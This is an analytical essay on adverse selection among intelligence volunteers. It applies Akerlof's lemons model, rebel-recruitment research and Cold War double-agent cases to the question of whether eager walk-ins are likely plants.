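# Adverse selection among volunteers, and why eagerness is read as a sign of a plant

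## The argument against eager volunteers and the terms it uses

Intelligence services seek out some human sources, while others volunteer. Services have long distrusted volunteers, mostly because of incentives. Once a recruiter is known to take volunteers, opponents have reason to send false ones and swindlers have reason to make secrets up. Economists call the general pattern *adverse selection*, in which a pool gets worse because one side cannot see the quality of those who come forward. A well-known example is the model of a used-car market that fills with bad cars, or "lemons". Many recruiters conclude that a keen stranger with good access is probably a plant.

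Suppose a man walks into an embassy and asks for the military attaché. He says he works in the host country's missile office. The embassy's intelligence officers have tried for two years to find a source there and failed. He has brought one document, which looks real. He offers to bring more every month, has already worked out where to leave them, and would like to start this week. The officers can't tell from his story whether he is a genuine traitor or was sent by the local security service, because either could have told the same story.

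### Terms

The man in the embassy is a *volunteer*, or *walk-in*, because he offered his services to a recruiter who had not approached him. In *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals*, a glossary for US Defense Department staff, Mark Reagan (2014) also counts people who telephone or write as volunteers. A *recruited source* is someone the recruiter found, studied and approached first, usually because of the person's *access*, the ability to get at papers, places or people the recruiter cares about. The two differ only in who made the first move, and they can have the same job, grievance and debts.

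A *plant* is a person whom an opponent sends, or places in view, so that the recruiter will take them on. The intelligence term is *dangle*, and older texts also use *provocation*. *Seeding* means putting plants into the pool from which a recruiter draws. Plants need not volunteer. In what Begoum, a CIA writer on double agents, calls a "stake-out", the opponent signs up someone the recruiter is likely to want and waits for the recruiter to approach them.

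A *fabricator* invents information or access for gain and does not work for an opponent. Begoum's *Observations on the Double Agent* separates fabricators from double agents by whom they work for, though people often group them together because both deceive the recruiter. A *double agent* does clandestine work for two services, tells at least one of them about the other, and withholds something important from one on the other's orders. Begoum also allows for the very rare agent whom one service manipulates without the agent's knowledge. Peddlers and fabricators work for themselves, so they are not anyone's agents and cannot be double agents. The CIA's *Field Double Agent Guide* (1960) makes the same distinction in almost the same words.

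The distinction between a double agent and a fabricator matters because a double agent may have an organisation behind him. It can give him real documents, coach him, and learn from the questions the recruiter asks. A fabricator has only what he can make up himself, so a check that exposes a fabricator may miss a plant. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart even afterwards. *Work With Walk-ins* (Serov, 1962), a paper that the head of Soviet military intelligence (the GRU) wrote for his officers, describes a man who claimed to be an American lieutenant and sold the Soviet embassy in Paris typewritten reports on US units in West Germany. The reports turned out to be an exercise for trainee typists. Serov thought the man could have been either a swindler or a NATO plant sent to identify Soviet officers.

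The term "double agent" also leaves open which side the agent is really on. Suppose an agent of service A comes to service B, confesses, and offers to work against A. He becomes a double agent either way, deceiving A if he means it and B if A sent him with that story. In Begoum's account, the important thing an agent sent by A holds back is that the offer was A's idea, and everything else he says may be true.

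*Feed material* is true information that an opponent gives away through a plant to make the plant credible. The opponent can sacrifice a lot to provide it. *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025) reconstructs the case of Aleksandr Zhomov, an officer in the KGB's domestic counterintelligence branch who was sent to the CIA in 1987. Zhomov warned the CIA that the KGB would send a series of false volunteers. The KGB sent them over the following months, which made his warning look like good reporting.

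*Bona fides* are evidence that a source is who they claim to be and is not under an opponent's control. One entry in Reagan's glossary covers only the first part, whether a person is who they say they are, and Zhomov would have passed that test because he described his real post accurately. The recruiter wants a *costly signal*, a sign that genuine volunteers can give and impostors cannot. Opponents use feed material to try to counterfeit such a signal. Begoum considers a walk-in who reveals something so sensitive that his service would surely never give it away, and still leaves open whether the man is honest or a provocation.

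### The argument, step by step

With the terms in place, the argument runs like this:

1. Opponents learn that the recruiter accepts volunteers.
2. Sending plants then pays opponents, and inventing secrets pays swindlers.
3. The pool of volunteers therefore fills with plants and fabricators.
4. Eagerness and unsolicited access are commoner among false volunteers than among genuine ones.
5. So the recruiter should suspect an eager volunteer.

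Some recruiters draw a stronger conclusion:

6. The recruiter should refuse volunteers.

Parts of this argument appear on both sides of the Cold War. Serov told his officers that most of the people who regularly came to Soviet embassies offering help brought "inventions" or documents of no value. This is roughly premise 3, at least for worthless offers. He also explained one benefit of sending plants. Local counterintelligence used such visits to see which embassy staff responded to the offer, and so to learn who the intelligence officers were and how they worked. By his account, a plant can be useful after a single conversation, even if the recruiter never takes him on.

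Serov's advice supports premise 4. He said that a letter-writer bent on provocation will boast about his position and exaggerate his access, whereas a well-disposed one will usually try to hide his identity for fear of trouble. Orleans reports a similar rule of thumb in the KGB's foreign intelligence branch, whose officers would have seen immediate willingness to spy, together with a ready-made plan for staying in touch, as signs of a dangle. The KGB's domestic branch sent Zhomov to the CIA, and he offered both. The CIA took him on anyway, though some of its senior officers were suspicious from the start.

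Practitioners mostly accept conclusion 5. Richard Helms, a former director of the CIA whom Reagan quotes, wrote that the possibility of provocation is always the first consideration with a walk-in. Conclusion 6 is more disputed, though services have often acted as if it were true. According to Serov, who wanted offers heard and assessed, GRU officers until about 1960 generally assumed that every offer was a provocation, turned it down, and told Moscow only when it was too late to correct a mistake. Orleans writes that James Angleton, the CIA's counterintelligence chief until 1974, worked from the view that all Soviet volunteers and defectors were likely provocations. The former KGB officer Victor Cherkashin, also in Reagan's glossary, recalled that fear of dangles led both the KGB and the CIA to turn away "countless volunteers".

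The step from 5 to 6 needs the premise, which people tend to leave unstated, that a recruiter cannot tell true volunteers from false ones well enough, with acceptable effort and risk, to make hearing them out worthwhile. Someone can consistently accept 5 and reject 6, as Begoum does. Begoum calls volunteers "tricky customers" and warns that provocation is always possible, but adds that volunteers made some of the CIA's best operations possible. For Begoum, handling them well is the test of a service's professional skill.

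### A bad pool and a bad sign

Recruiters often conflate two claims that the numbered list separates: the claim about the make-up of the pool (premises 1 to 3) and the claim about what can be inferred from a sign about one person in it (premise 4).

The *base rates* are the shares of plants, fabricators and genuine volunteers in the pool before the recruiter has examined anyone. If plants are common, a volunteer deserves suspicion before he says anything. The value of a sign depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more often the sign appears among one kind of volunteer than among another. A sign that appears equally often among plants and genuine volunteers does not help tell them apart, even if it looks suspicious.

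The CIA's guide suggests asking a prospective double agent to sign a statement saying that if the other side ever holds him and uses him for propaganda, that will be evidence that it coerced him. The guide notes that refusal to sign may indicate hostile control, but may also indicate timidity. The officer therefore learns very little from a refusal unless plants refuse much more often than honest candidates do.

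The claim that many volunteers are plants and the claim that eagerness is a sign of a plant can each be true without the other. If many volunteers are plants but genuine volunteers are eager just as often, the recruiter should distrust every volunteer equally, whether hesitant or eager. If plants are rare but nearly always eager, an eager volunteer is a worse risk than a hesitant one but may still be more likely genuine than not, because genuine volunteers far outnumber plants and some of them are eager too. The recruiter therefore needs to know the base rate of plants among volunteers before concluding that an eager volunteer is probably one.

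Another problem with premise 4 is that every volunteer's offer of access is unsolicited, so this trait cannot separate false volunteers from genuine ones. At most it separates volunteers from recruited sources, and that comparison is already part of the argument about the pool. An officer who marks a man down for being a walk-in, and again because his offer was unsolicited, has counted one fact twice. Eagerness has a milder version of the same problem, since anyone who walks into a foreign embassy to offer secrets is fairly eager. To add anything, premise 4 has to be about something more specific, such as unusual haste, a contact plan prepared in advance, or a suspiciously close fit between the offer and what the officers lack.

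Base rates are also hard to find. The CIA's guide, which draws on a two-year study of the agency's double-agent cases, reports that more than half began when an agent of a hostile service volunteered, that these had been the most rewarding kind, and that provocation was the least common origin. These figures are weak evidence against premise 3 because they cover only double-agent cases that the CIA took on. They leave out the people it turned away and fabricators, who by the guide's definition are not agents. The CIA would also presumably have recorded an undetected plant as an honest walk-in.

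Serov's gloomier impression is compatible with the CIA's figures. He was describing people who came to the door, while the CIA was describing cases that had already passed some screening. A worthless caller also need not be a plant. The term "false volunteer" covers people with quite different motives, so plants and fabricators need separate base rates, and a sign that identifies plants may not identify fabricators.

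### Two ways to be wrong

A recruiter who has to answer yes or no can make a *false acceptance*, taking on a plant or a fabricator, or a *false rejection*, turning away a genuine volunteer. With the same evidence, a stricter rule leads to fewer false acceptances but more false rejections. Only better evidence reduces both. How strict to be therefore depends on how bad each mistake would be as well as how likely the person is to be false, so conclusion 6 does not follow from a high base rate of plants alone. If one genuine volunteer is worth a great deal and a plant does limited harm, it could make sense to hear volunteers out even when most of them are false.

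One of the two mistakes can also lead to the other. The CIA's acceptance of Zhomov was a false acceptance, and according to Orleans, some of Zhomov's reporting on dangles apparently led the CIA to discard information from Sergey Fedorenko, a genuine Russian volunteer, because it thought he might be under KGB control.

Recruiters get much better feedback about volunteers they wrongly accept than about those they wrongly refuse. A fabricator's documents fail a check, or a plant eventually slips up, but a genuine volunteer who is refused usually goes home and is not heard from again. Serov describes an exception, though an unclear one. In May 1959 two men offered to sell the Soviet military attaché in Stockholm information about a naval base. The attaché turned them away and then reported them to the Swedish defence ministry. Swedish newspapers announced their arrest for espionage the following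 March. Serov considered the refusal a blunder because the men might really have wanted to help. At their trial, however, they said they had only been trying to trick the embassy out of two thousand kroner.

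## How an open door changes who volunteers

According to premises 1 to 3 of the argument, the pool of volunteers gets worse once word gets round that a recruiter accepts them. The best-known model of a pool getting worse comes from the economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). The model fits fabricators fairly well but plants rather badly.

### The used-car model

Someone who buys a new car doesn't know whether it is a good one or a lemon, but after driving it for a year, they have a good idea. People shopping for a used car can't tell the difference, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price, which depends on how good buyers expect the average used car to be. That price is too low for a good car, so owners of good cars mostly keep them, while owners of lemons are glad to sell. The cars for sale are therefore worse on average than the cars on the road. Buyers come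 to expect this and offer less, and then the owners of the next-best cars keep theirs too.

Akerlof also gives an example in which the market disappears altogether. Suppose the quality of cars, *x*, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner thinks a car of quality *x* is worth *x*, and a potential buyer thinks it is worth 1.5*x*. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so if everyone could see quality, there would be plenty of sales to make. Now hide the quality from buyers:

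- At a price *p*, owners sell only the cars that are worth less than *p* to them, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2.
- A buyer values that average car at 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*.
- This is less than *p*, so nobody buys.

At a price of 1, for instance, the cars for sale have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 on average to a buyer. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the best quarter of those cars withdraw them, and the remaining cars are worth only about 0.56 on average. No price leads to a sale, although every car has a willing seller and a willing buyer.

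Akerlof applies the same reasoning to dishonesty. Cheats cost their victims money, but they also drive honest sellers out of business, and he counts the lost honest trade as part of the cost of cheating. Recruiters suffer an equivalent loss when genuine volunteers stay away.

Akerlof's other main example is health insurance for Americans over 65. If an insurer raises its premiums to cover the risk, the healthiest customers leave and the remaining applicants are sicker on average. In a footnote, Akerlof quotes a 1957 textbook which says that insurers are likely to "give a second look" to people who apply without being approached by an agent. Someone who goes looking for cover may know something about their health that the insurer doesn't. Recruiters distinguish between walk-ins and recruited sources for a similar reason.

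### From cars to volunteers

| Used cars | Recruitment |
|---|---|
| The owner knows whether the car is a lemon, and the buyer doesn't. | The volunteer knows whether an opponent sent him and whether his secrets are real, and the recruiter doesn't. |
| Good cars and lemons sell at one price. | Everyone who comes to the door gets the same terms. |
| Owners of good cars keep them. | Genuine volunteers stay at home. |
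| No car changes hands at any price. | The recruiter stops taking volunteers. |

The "price" in the second row includes more than money. It also covers how long the volunteer has to wait, how hostile the questions are, and how likely the recruiter is to take him on. A recruiter who expects mostly fakes will offer worse terms on all of these, and unless he can tell who is genuine, he will offer the same terms to genuine volunteers.

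In Akerlof's model the best cars leave the market first because their owners give up the most by selling. The best volunteers may drop out first for a similar reason. An official with excellent access probably has more to lose than a clerk with little, so poor terms might put him off sooner. This is less certain than it is for cars, because Akerlof's sellers care only about the price, whereas an official who hates his government may accept poor terms.

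Akerlof's arithmetic also differs in starting with a fixed stock of cars, so the average falls only because good ones leave. Premises 1 to 3 are mainly about bad volunteers arriving. Akerlof comes closer to this in a remark about Indian food markets, where housewives had to pick stones out of the rice. Someone had added the stones on purpose, and they matched the rice in colour and shape.

### Who decides to come forward

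A simple rule covers the arrivals. A person comes forward when

chance of acceptance × reward > cost + risk

"Cost" means the effort and expense of making the approach, and "risk" means the expected loss if it goes wrong. Both are very different for the three kinds of volunteer.

A *genuine volunteer* may want money, a new life abroad, revenge, or the satisfaction of helping a cause. He risks prison or execution, and he takes on much of that risk by walking into the embassy, whether or not the officers accept him. The trip therefore makes sense only if he has a decent chance of being accepted.

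A *fabricator* wants payment, and his material may take little more than an afternoon to type. He usually risks little because he has betrayed no secrets, although the two men who tried to trick the Soviet embassy in Stockholm did end up in court. Trying can therefore be worthwhile even when he expects to fail.

Suppose a fabricator and a genuine volunteer both value being accepted at 1,000 units. The drawbacks and risks of volunteering amount to 50 units for the fabricator and 400 for the genuine volunteer. The fabricator then comes forward if he thinks his chance of acceptance is better than 5%, and the genuine volunteer only if he thinks his is better than 40%. If the recruiter's reputation for taking volunteers raises the apparent chance from 2% to 20%, the fabricator comes forward but the genuine volunteer still doesn't. Genuine volunteers who do come forward at such low odds have unusually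 strong motives or unusually little to lose, and most of them would have come anyway.

For a *plant*, the opponent's service weighs the benefits against the drawbacks. The benefits are what it learns about the recruiter's officers, methods and interests, plus the time it makes the recruiter waste. The drawbacks include the staff and feed material it has to commit and the danger that the plant will change sides in earnest. The rule also needs an extra term for plants because, as Serov pointed out, a single visit can show the opponent who the intelligence officers are. If that knowledge outweighs the drawbacks of the visit, the opponent gains by sending people even when the recruiter turns every one of them away. A lower acceptance rate should therefore discourage fabricators, who get nothing from a refusal, more reliably than it discourages plants. To discourage plants as well, the recruiter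 has to reveal less at the first meeting.

### A pool of 100

The following example uses invented numbers to show how an open door might change a recruiter's pool of volunteers over a year.

| | Genuine | Plants | Fabricators | Total | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before people know about the open door | 20 | 2 | 10 | 32 | 62.5% |
| Afterwards | 20 | 10 | 70 | 100 | 20% |
| Afterwards, with harsh treatment | 10 | 10 | 70 | 90 | 11% |

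Between the first row and the second, the share of genuine volunteers falls by more than two thirds, but their number stays at 20. The recruiter has more work and more chances to make a mistake, because he now sees five people for each genuine volunteer instead of 1.6.

In the third row, the recruiter reacts to all the fakes by treating everyone harshly, and half the genuine volunteers give up. This part of the example resembles Akerlof's market, where good sellers leave because the terms are bad. The recruiter now sees nine people for each genuine one. His harshness has made his suspicion more accurate, because a higher share of the people he sees are false. This row is based on the assumption that no plant or fabricator gives up, which makes the recruiter's results look worse than they would be. Plants have orders to persist, but some fabricators would surely look for an easier victim.

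The second row depends on an even more important assumption, that the open door attracts no extra genuine volunteers. It should attract at least a few under the entry rule, because their chance of acceptance has gone up too. If their number doubled to 40 and the false volunteers stayed at 80, a third of the pool would be genuine. The recruiter would need about 133 genuine volunteers to get back to 62.5%. So the pool gets worse unless the open door increases the number of genuine volunteers by roughly the same factor as false ones. How much worse depends on how many extra genuine volunteers come forward, which the recruiter will usually have to guess.

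A volunteer from the pool of 100 is probably false, since 80 of the 100 are, but he is probably not a plant, since only ten are. A recruiter who says "this man is probably a plant" is mistaking fabricators for plants, and may look for an opponent's involvement in stories that a swindler made up alone.

Plants matter more once the recruiter has dealt with the fabricators. Suppose he can spot every fabricator by checking documents. Before the open door, 22 people would pass his checks, of whom two (9%) would be plants. Afterwards, 30 would pass, of whom ten (a third) would be plants.

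### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Plants differ from lemons because they come from an opponent who studies the recruiter's policy and can adapt to it. When a car buyer starts checking the brakes, no one responds by building a car with excellent brakes and a hidden fault elsewhere. But if the embassy starts trusting people who bring real documents, the opponent can supply real documents. If the embassy stops taking walk-ins, the opponent can arrange a stake-out of the kind Begoum describes and wait for the embassy to make the approach.

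So the opponent chose to put ten plants in the pool of 100, and it could have chosen three or 40. An opponent that wants the recruiter to believe its plants should send only a few good ones, since too many would make the recruiter suspicious of all volunteers. An opponent that mainly wants to stop real traitors from getting a hearing could send many plants and not mind if the recruiter catches some. Akerlof's model can't predict which the opponent will do, because nobody in it is trying to influence what buyers believe about the market as a whole.

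Another difference is that a plant can be worth much less than zero. The worst car in Akerlof's example has a quality of zero, so a buyer who pays almost nothing for it loses almost nothing. But a plant can expose officers and other sources even if the recruiter never pays him, so a recruiter can't protect himself by making low offers the way a car buyer can.

Fabricators are closer to Akerlof's car sellers, because each acts alone and wants to make a sale. The main difference is that fabricators can invent as much false information as buyers will take.

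The comparison also understates what recruiters can do. Akerlof assumes that buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones at all, whereas a recruiter can ask questions, check answers and wait. How much better the chosen recruits are than the volunteers as a whole depends on what the recruiter can find out.

### What happens when joining a rebel army gets easier

Records from intelligence services are a poor test of premise 3 because they mostly cover people the services accepted. Rebel groups show more clearly how easier entry changes who joins. Like intelligence services, they need people they can trust but can't directly observe applicants' motives. However, researchers have studied weak commitment among rebel recruits, which isn't the same as hostile control. An opportunist wants pay or plunder and may desert when things get difficult, while a plant may be thoroughly committed to the other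 side.

The political scientist Jeremy Weinstein argues in *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment* (Weinstein, 2005) that money can harm rebel groups. Leaders with resources can recruit by offering quick rewards, which attract large numbers of opportunists. Leaders without resources can only make promises about what will follow victory, and they rely on social ties to make those promises believable. Opportunists stay away from these groups, so most of the people who join are willing to work for a distant gain.

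*Inside Rebellion* (Weinstein, 2006) develops the theory, calling the committed recruits "investors" and the opportunists "consumers". It draws on interviews with nearly 200 fighters and civilians and compares four groups in three countries. The National Resistance Army in Uganda had little money and relied on ethnic ties, while Renamo in Mozambique had a foreign patron. In Peru, the Shining Path's national organisation built on ideology, but its committee in the Upper Huallaga Valley lived off the drug trade. Weinstein found that Renamo and the Upper Huallaga committee, which had easy money, filled up with opportunists, had poor discipline and abused civilians widely. The other two groups attracted committed recruits and were more selective in their violence.

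The comparison within Peru is probably the most useful, since both groups belonged to one movement and fought one government. Still, there were only four groups, and no one assigned the money at random. Leaders who care about loot may go looking for it, in which case the leaders would explain both the wealth and the bad recruits. Collier and Hoeffler (2005), in *Resource Rents, Governance, and Conflict*, thought Weinstein's 2005 result was the most important in the journal issue they were commenting on, and compared it to Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. But they also called it a hypothesis, based on theory and evidence from individual groups, that researchers had yet to test against data from many countries.

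Another problem is that many of these people were not volunteers in this report's sense. *Recruitment* (Weinstein, 2012), a chapter of the same book, describes how the National Resistance Army sought out university students through a secret urban network, and how Renamo enlisted Mozambican exiles in Rhodesia and offered them salaries. So the evidence is about how an offer changes who accepts it, regardless of who approached whom.

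Kolby Hanson, another political scientist, tested the idea more directly. *Good Times and Bad Apples* (Hanson, 2020) examines what happens to rebel groups when the government stops attacking them and lets them recruit openly. Life as a rebel becomes safer and more comfortable, so more people want to join. Hanson argues that this weakens the groups in the long run, because danger and hardship had kept out the less committed.

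The fullest account of the experiment is in Hanson's doctoral dissertation, *Rebel Organizations in Crackdown and Truce* (Hanson, 2019). In three regions of Northeast India with separatist movements, local research assistants looked for young men in places where rebels recruit. They found 129 at the offices of volunteer organisations that do community work, and 246 at roadsides, tea shops and other hangouts. Hanson treated the volunteers as the more committed group. Each man read about imaginary rebel groups and rated from 1 to 5 how likely "someone like you" would be to join. Hanson randomly varied six features of the groups, including pay and living conditions, whether the government had offered a ceasefire, and how strict the discipline was.

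Moving from no wages and a hard life to low wages and an acceptable life raised the rating by nearly three quarters of a point among the men from the hangouts, but by 0.3 points among the community volunteers. A ceasefire offer raised it by a further quarter of a point among the men from the hangouts and had almost no effect among the community volunteers.

Hanson also worked out who would join if both kinds of men were equally common. When the group paid nothing, just under 10% said that most or all people like them would join, and about three quarters of these were community volunteers. When it paid low wages, 16% did, and half were community volunteers. The number of committed joiners hardly changed, from about seven in every 100 men to eight, while the number of uncommitted ones roughly tripled. The first two rows of the invented pool show much the same pattern, where easier entry adds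 bad recruits without driving away good ones.

These were answers about imaginary groups, and saying that people like you would join is very different from joining. Hanson also judged commitment mainly by where the men spent their time. The community volunteers reported more helpful behaviour, but only by 0.1 to 0.4 standard deviations. They were also younger and better educated, although controlling for this barely changed the results. Because the experiment changed pay and living conditions together, it can't separate their effects.

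Hanson's interviews give some evidence from real groups. In 1997 India offered a ceasefire to the Naga rebels but kept up its crackdown on the nearby Meitei rebels. Of 24 Naga interviewees, 18 said that more fighters were joining for the wrong reasons than twenty years earlier, and 16 of them dated the change to the first few years after the ceasefire. Only one of nine Meitei interviewees said the same. If the Naga answers were just old rebels complaining about the young, one would expect to hear the same complaint from the Meitei side. The comparison group is small, though, and all the interviewees were relying on memory.

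Making joining unpleasant has two drawbacks as a way to screen volunteers. First, it may deter the people recruiters want. In the experiment, strict discipline lowered willingness to join by about a quarter of a point in both groups of men, and it bothered the community volunteers at least as much as the others. Second, hardship filters out only people who came for comfort. It should deter some fabricators, who, like Hanson's opportunists, want easy money. But a plant already gets a salary from the service that sent him, and enduring hardship is part of his job. The rebel studies are therefore more relevant to the 70 fabricators in the pool than to the ten plants.

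A worse pool also need not mean worse recruits, if the recruiter can find out enough about the people in it. In the pool of 100, a check that caught nine out of ten false volunteers and no genuine ones would leave 20 genuine and eight false. The remaining group would be 71% genuine, which is better than the unchecked pool before the open door. *Who Can We Trust with a Gun?* (Forney 2015) studied three civil militias that operated in Sierra Leone from 1992 to 2001, during a civil war in which diamonds gave opportunists a strong reason to fight. Forney found that leaders with good connections among civilians could learn about applicants' motives and skills and reject bad applicants, even when the pool was full of opportunists. In Forney's view, Weinstein's theory fits these militias poorly.

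The Naga groups tried something that sounds similar, but it failed. According to Hanson, most of the major factions began asking recruits for a letter from their village chief or council vouching for their behavior. Recruits pressed the elders to sign, and the elders were happy to see troublesome young men find work, so the letters were weak evidence of good behavior. One likely reason for the difference is that Forney's recruiters gathered the information themselves, while the Naga applicants brought their own references. Embassy officers are usually closer to the Naga position. They can't ask around at the missile office about the man in front of them, so they rely mostly on what he brought with him.

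## Plants sent by an opponent

The ten plants in the invented pool of 100 volunteers were an assumption, but intelligence services on both sides of the Cold War did send plants, and former officers have supplied some numbers. Premises 2 and 3 are about plants who volunteer, whereas many of the best-documented plants put themselves where the recruiter would find them and let him make the approach.

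### What the sender gains

The best evidence about motives comes from texts that services wrote for their own officers. Begoum, writing for the CIA in 1962, listed what a double agent can do for the side that controls him. Soviet instructors looked at the matter from the receiving end in a top-secret textbook of 1971 on how to spot plants, whose main points are available in English in The Interpreter's *Notes on Exposure of the Enemy’s Set-Ups* (2018). Along with one later case, these texts suggest the following reasons for sending a plant:

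- He identifies the recruiter's officers, and sometimes its other agents. The Soviet instructors quoted a British counterintelligence document which recommended plants so good that a Soviet-bloc service would eventually move them from contact with its embassy into its secret network.
- He learns how the recruiter works and what it wants to know. Even the equipment is informative. A service that hands out modern automatic transmitters, Begoum notes, probably has good technical support.
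- He passes false information, either about the opponent's intelligence service or about its government's intentions. Begoum considered the latter so delicate that it needed approval from national headquarters.
- He uses up the recruiter's time. In 1987 the CIA knowingly ran a series of KGB plants to protect Zhomov, who had warned of them, and Orleans writes that this took up most of the Moscow station's resources.
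- He causes a scandal. Begoum describes Soviet-controlled agents who worked for a Western service for a year or two, then went home and denounced it on the radio. More often, the Soviets did this when an operation was dying anyway.
- He tries to recruit the officer who runs him. As a last job, the plant can reveal that he was under the other side's control all along, point out that the officer's career is finished, and suggest changing sides.

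These aims require very different plants. A plant who passes false information for years has to stay believable throughout, while one sent to identify officers may need only a single visit. If the aim is a scandal, the opponent itself will expose the plant.

### Plants for the recruiter to catch

According to the notes in The Interpreter, the Soviet instructors also suspected that their opponents made some plants obvious on purpose. They thought the opponents expected the Soviets to catch these plants and then be reluctant to deal with people who really wanted to help.

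As an invented example, suppose 30 volunteers come to an embassy. Ten are clumsy plants, and the officers catch all ten. The other 20 are genuine, but the officers have to guess how many plants they missed. If they believe they usually catch half, they will conclude that ten of the remaining 20 are plants. Say a genuine volunteer is worth 100 units to them and a plant does 200 units of harm. Taking on one of the 20 then looks like an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 200, an average loss of 50, so they turn all 20 away.

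The officers' reasoning was sound except for the assumption that the plants they caught were a fair sample of those the opponent sends. If the opponent made those ten easy to catch, the officers could not tell from catching them how many better ones had got through.

Here the opponent wants the recruiter to disbelieve the plant, and then to disbelieve the next person who comes in as well, whereas ordinary deception fails when the recruiter stops believing the plant. The recruiter ends up overestimating the base rate of plants among volunteers. This kind of deception also takes far fewer resources, because the opponent needs no feed material and little training, and can use people who know nothing worth betraying. The drawback is that obvious plants also make the recruiter more suspicious of the opponent's convincing ones, unless a convincing one earns trust by denouncing the others, as Zhomov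 did.

It's hard to tell how often anyone has done this deliberately. The instructors were guessing at Western motives, and a plant who is clumsy on purpose looks the same as one who is just clumsy. In the next case in the notes, from 1968, the Czechoslovak embassy in Paris received three issues of a classified aviation journal from an unknown sender. A man the instructors call "Albert" then came to ask whether the journals had arrived. The officer who met him was evasive, and Albert left without giving an address and didn't come back. The embassy couldn't verify him, though its officers may have been too cautious. The case shows how a service can lose a possible source through fear of plants, but not that anyone had planned to create that fear.

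A plant can also discredit a genuine volunteer while the recruiter still believes in the plant, as Zhomov did to Fedorenko.

A recruiter who catches a plant doesn't have to drop him. Begoum suggests that a service might keep running him, without the other side realising he has been caught, to see what material it gives away or to tie up its staff. The CIA was running some KGB plants in this way in 1985, when Aldrich Ames, one of its counterintelligence officers, began selling secrets to the KGB. Orleans writes that the first names Ames sold were those of plants the CIA had spotted. Ames thought this fairly harmless, since the KGB wouldn't punish its own people. But the KGB also learned from the names which plants had failed, and so how to make better ones.

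### The Cuban agents

Cuba ran the best-documented large programme. In June 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, drove out of Czechoslovakia and gave himself up to US diplomats in Vienna. He said he had worked with double agents in at least 55 operations against the CIA. The newspaper columnists Anderson and Van Atta reported in *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War* that he told the CIA nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 was a double agent.

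The usual figure for Cuba's double agents is four dozen over almost three decades. It comes from Brian Latell, a retired CIA analyst who interviewed Aspillaga in 2007 and whose findings appear in MercoPress' *Fidel Castro an unchallenged master-spy, admits veteran CIA analyst in a book* (2012). The Cuban government revealed fewer. A month after Aspillaga defected, it began a television series about the CIA in which some of its double agents appeared. *How the CIA burned its fingers* (Painter, 1992), a review of a book about the affair, gives the total as 26 Cubans and one Italian. One of them had worked inside the CIA's operations for 21 years, and the others for an average of 15.

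Both sources had reasons to exaggerate. Defectors want to seem important, and a former senior US intelligence official told the *Miami Herald* in 1987 that Aspillaga sounded "more like a cop" than a major counterintelligence officer. Cuba wanted to humiliate the CIA. Still, a defector and the government he had betrayed gave much the same account, and Cuban television backed it up with film of US diplomats picking up bags in the woods outside Havana.

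The Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim* describes a July 1987 press conference by ten of the agents that illustrates several of the sender's gains. The agents showed reporters CIA-supplied radios hidden in a picnic basket and toolboxes, and hollow imitation rocks in which the CIA had left money. They said their contacts kept asking about Castro's health and travel. Cuba also accused 151 current and former employees of the US mission of spying, and Washington withdrew at least two officials. One of the ten, Ignacio Rodriguez, boasted that the CIA would now "have a hard time placing its agents in other countries."

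The agents first said they went public because the CIA had found them out, and later said they only wanted to expose its intrigues. But with Aspillaga in American hands, they were probably of little further use as secret agents. Cuba seems to have been getting a last benefit from a finished operation, much as Begoum describes.

Nobody has said how many of these agents volunteered, and accounts conflict about how they started. All ten at the press conference said they were already working for Cuban intelligence when they met the CIA. One of them, Dulce Maria Santiesteban, said the CIA had recruited her in Spain in 1976. According to Painter, the Cuban service knew that the CIA was likely to approach Cubans who worked abroad, in jobs from trading to deep-sea fishing. It told the most likely targets in advance what to do, and they joined when the CIA approached them, which made them stake-outs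 in Begoum's sense.

Latell's version is different. Coffey (2012), in *Castro's Secrets*, a review of Latell's book in the CIA's own journal, writes that Cuba "discovered and flipped" more than four dozen CIA spies, which would make them genuine recruits whom Cuba caught and turned. But Coffey also quotes a defector who said that when the Cubans learned a CIA officer was interested in someone, "we'd beat them to the punch," which sounds more like a stake-out. Both may well have happened. According to Anderson and Van Atta, Aspillaga said that most of the agents had either been loyal to Castro from the beginning or changed sides later. A former Cuban officer named Riera, whose story is in Contralínea's *The CIA Operations against the Mexican Guerrilla*, also named agents of both kinds.

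Neither kind supports premise 3. An agent the Cubans caught and turned wasn't a plant when the CIA recruited him. A stake-out was a plant from the start, but he was among the people the CIA might approach, so a rule against walk-ins wouldn't have kept him out. Such a rule might have made things worse by pushing the CIA towards the people Cuba had prepared for it.

Some Cuban plants did come forward on their own. *Infiltration, seduction among Cuban spy tactics in U.S* (Johnson, 2002) describes double agents who arrived in the United States posing as defectors. They infiltrated exile groups, federal agencies or Radio Martí, the US government station that broadcasts to Cuba, then stirred up quarrels or returned to Havana. These are the kind of cases needed to support premise 3.

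### East Germany and the Soviet Union

Markus Wolf, the East German spymaster, made the boldest claim about control. Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* quotes a passage from his memoirs about the late 1980s, in which he wrote that every CIA agent who had worked in East Germany had either become a double agent or been "working for us from the start." Two other former East German officers, Klaus Eichner and Andreas Dobbert, made a weaker claim in 2009. They wrote that they had detected every CIA operation on their territory, but a service can detect an operation without having a plant in it.

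All three men had reason to boast, but Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, also said that double agents had duped the agency in East Germany and Cuba. Wolf's claim is hard to use as evidence for premise 3 because he counted agents his side had turned together with agents who were false from the start. He also identified a CIA officer in West Germany who was recruiting East Germans, and sent double agents to that officer. These agents were certainly plants, but they may have waited for the officer to make the offer instead of volunteering.

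The Free Beacon takes its total from Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, who counted nearly 100 false recruits in Cuba, East Germany and the Soviet Union (and later Russia). If about four dozen were Cuban, that leaves roughly 50 for the others. The figure deserves some caution, because Fischer sued the CIA in 1996, saying that it mistreated him for criticising its handling of the Ames case, and because he sees plants where others see genuine sources. In a letter to the *Washington Times*, Fischer (2015) argued that Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet engineer whom the CIA regards as one of its best sources of the Cold War, was a KGB double agent.

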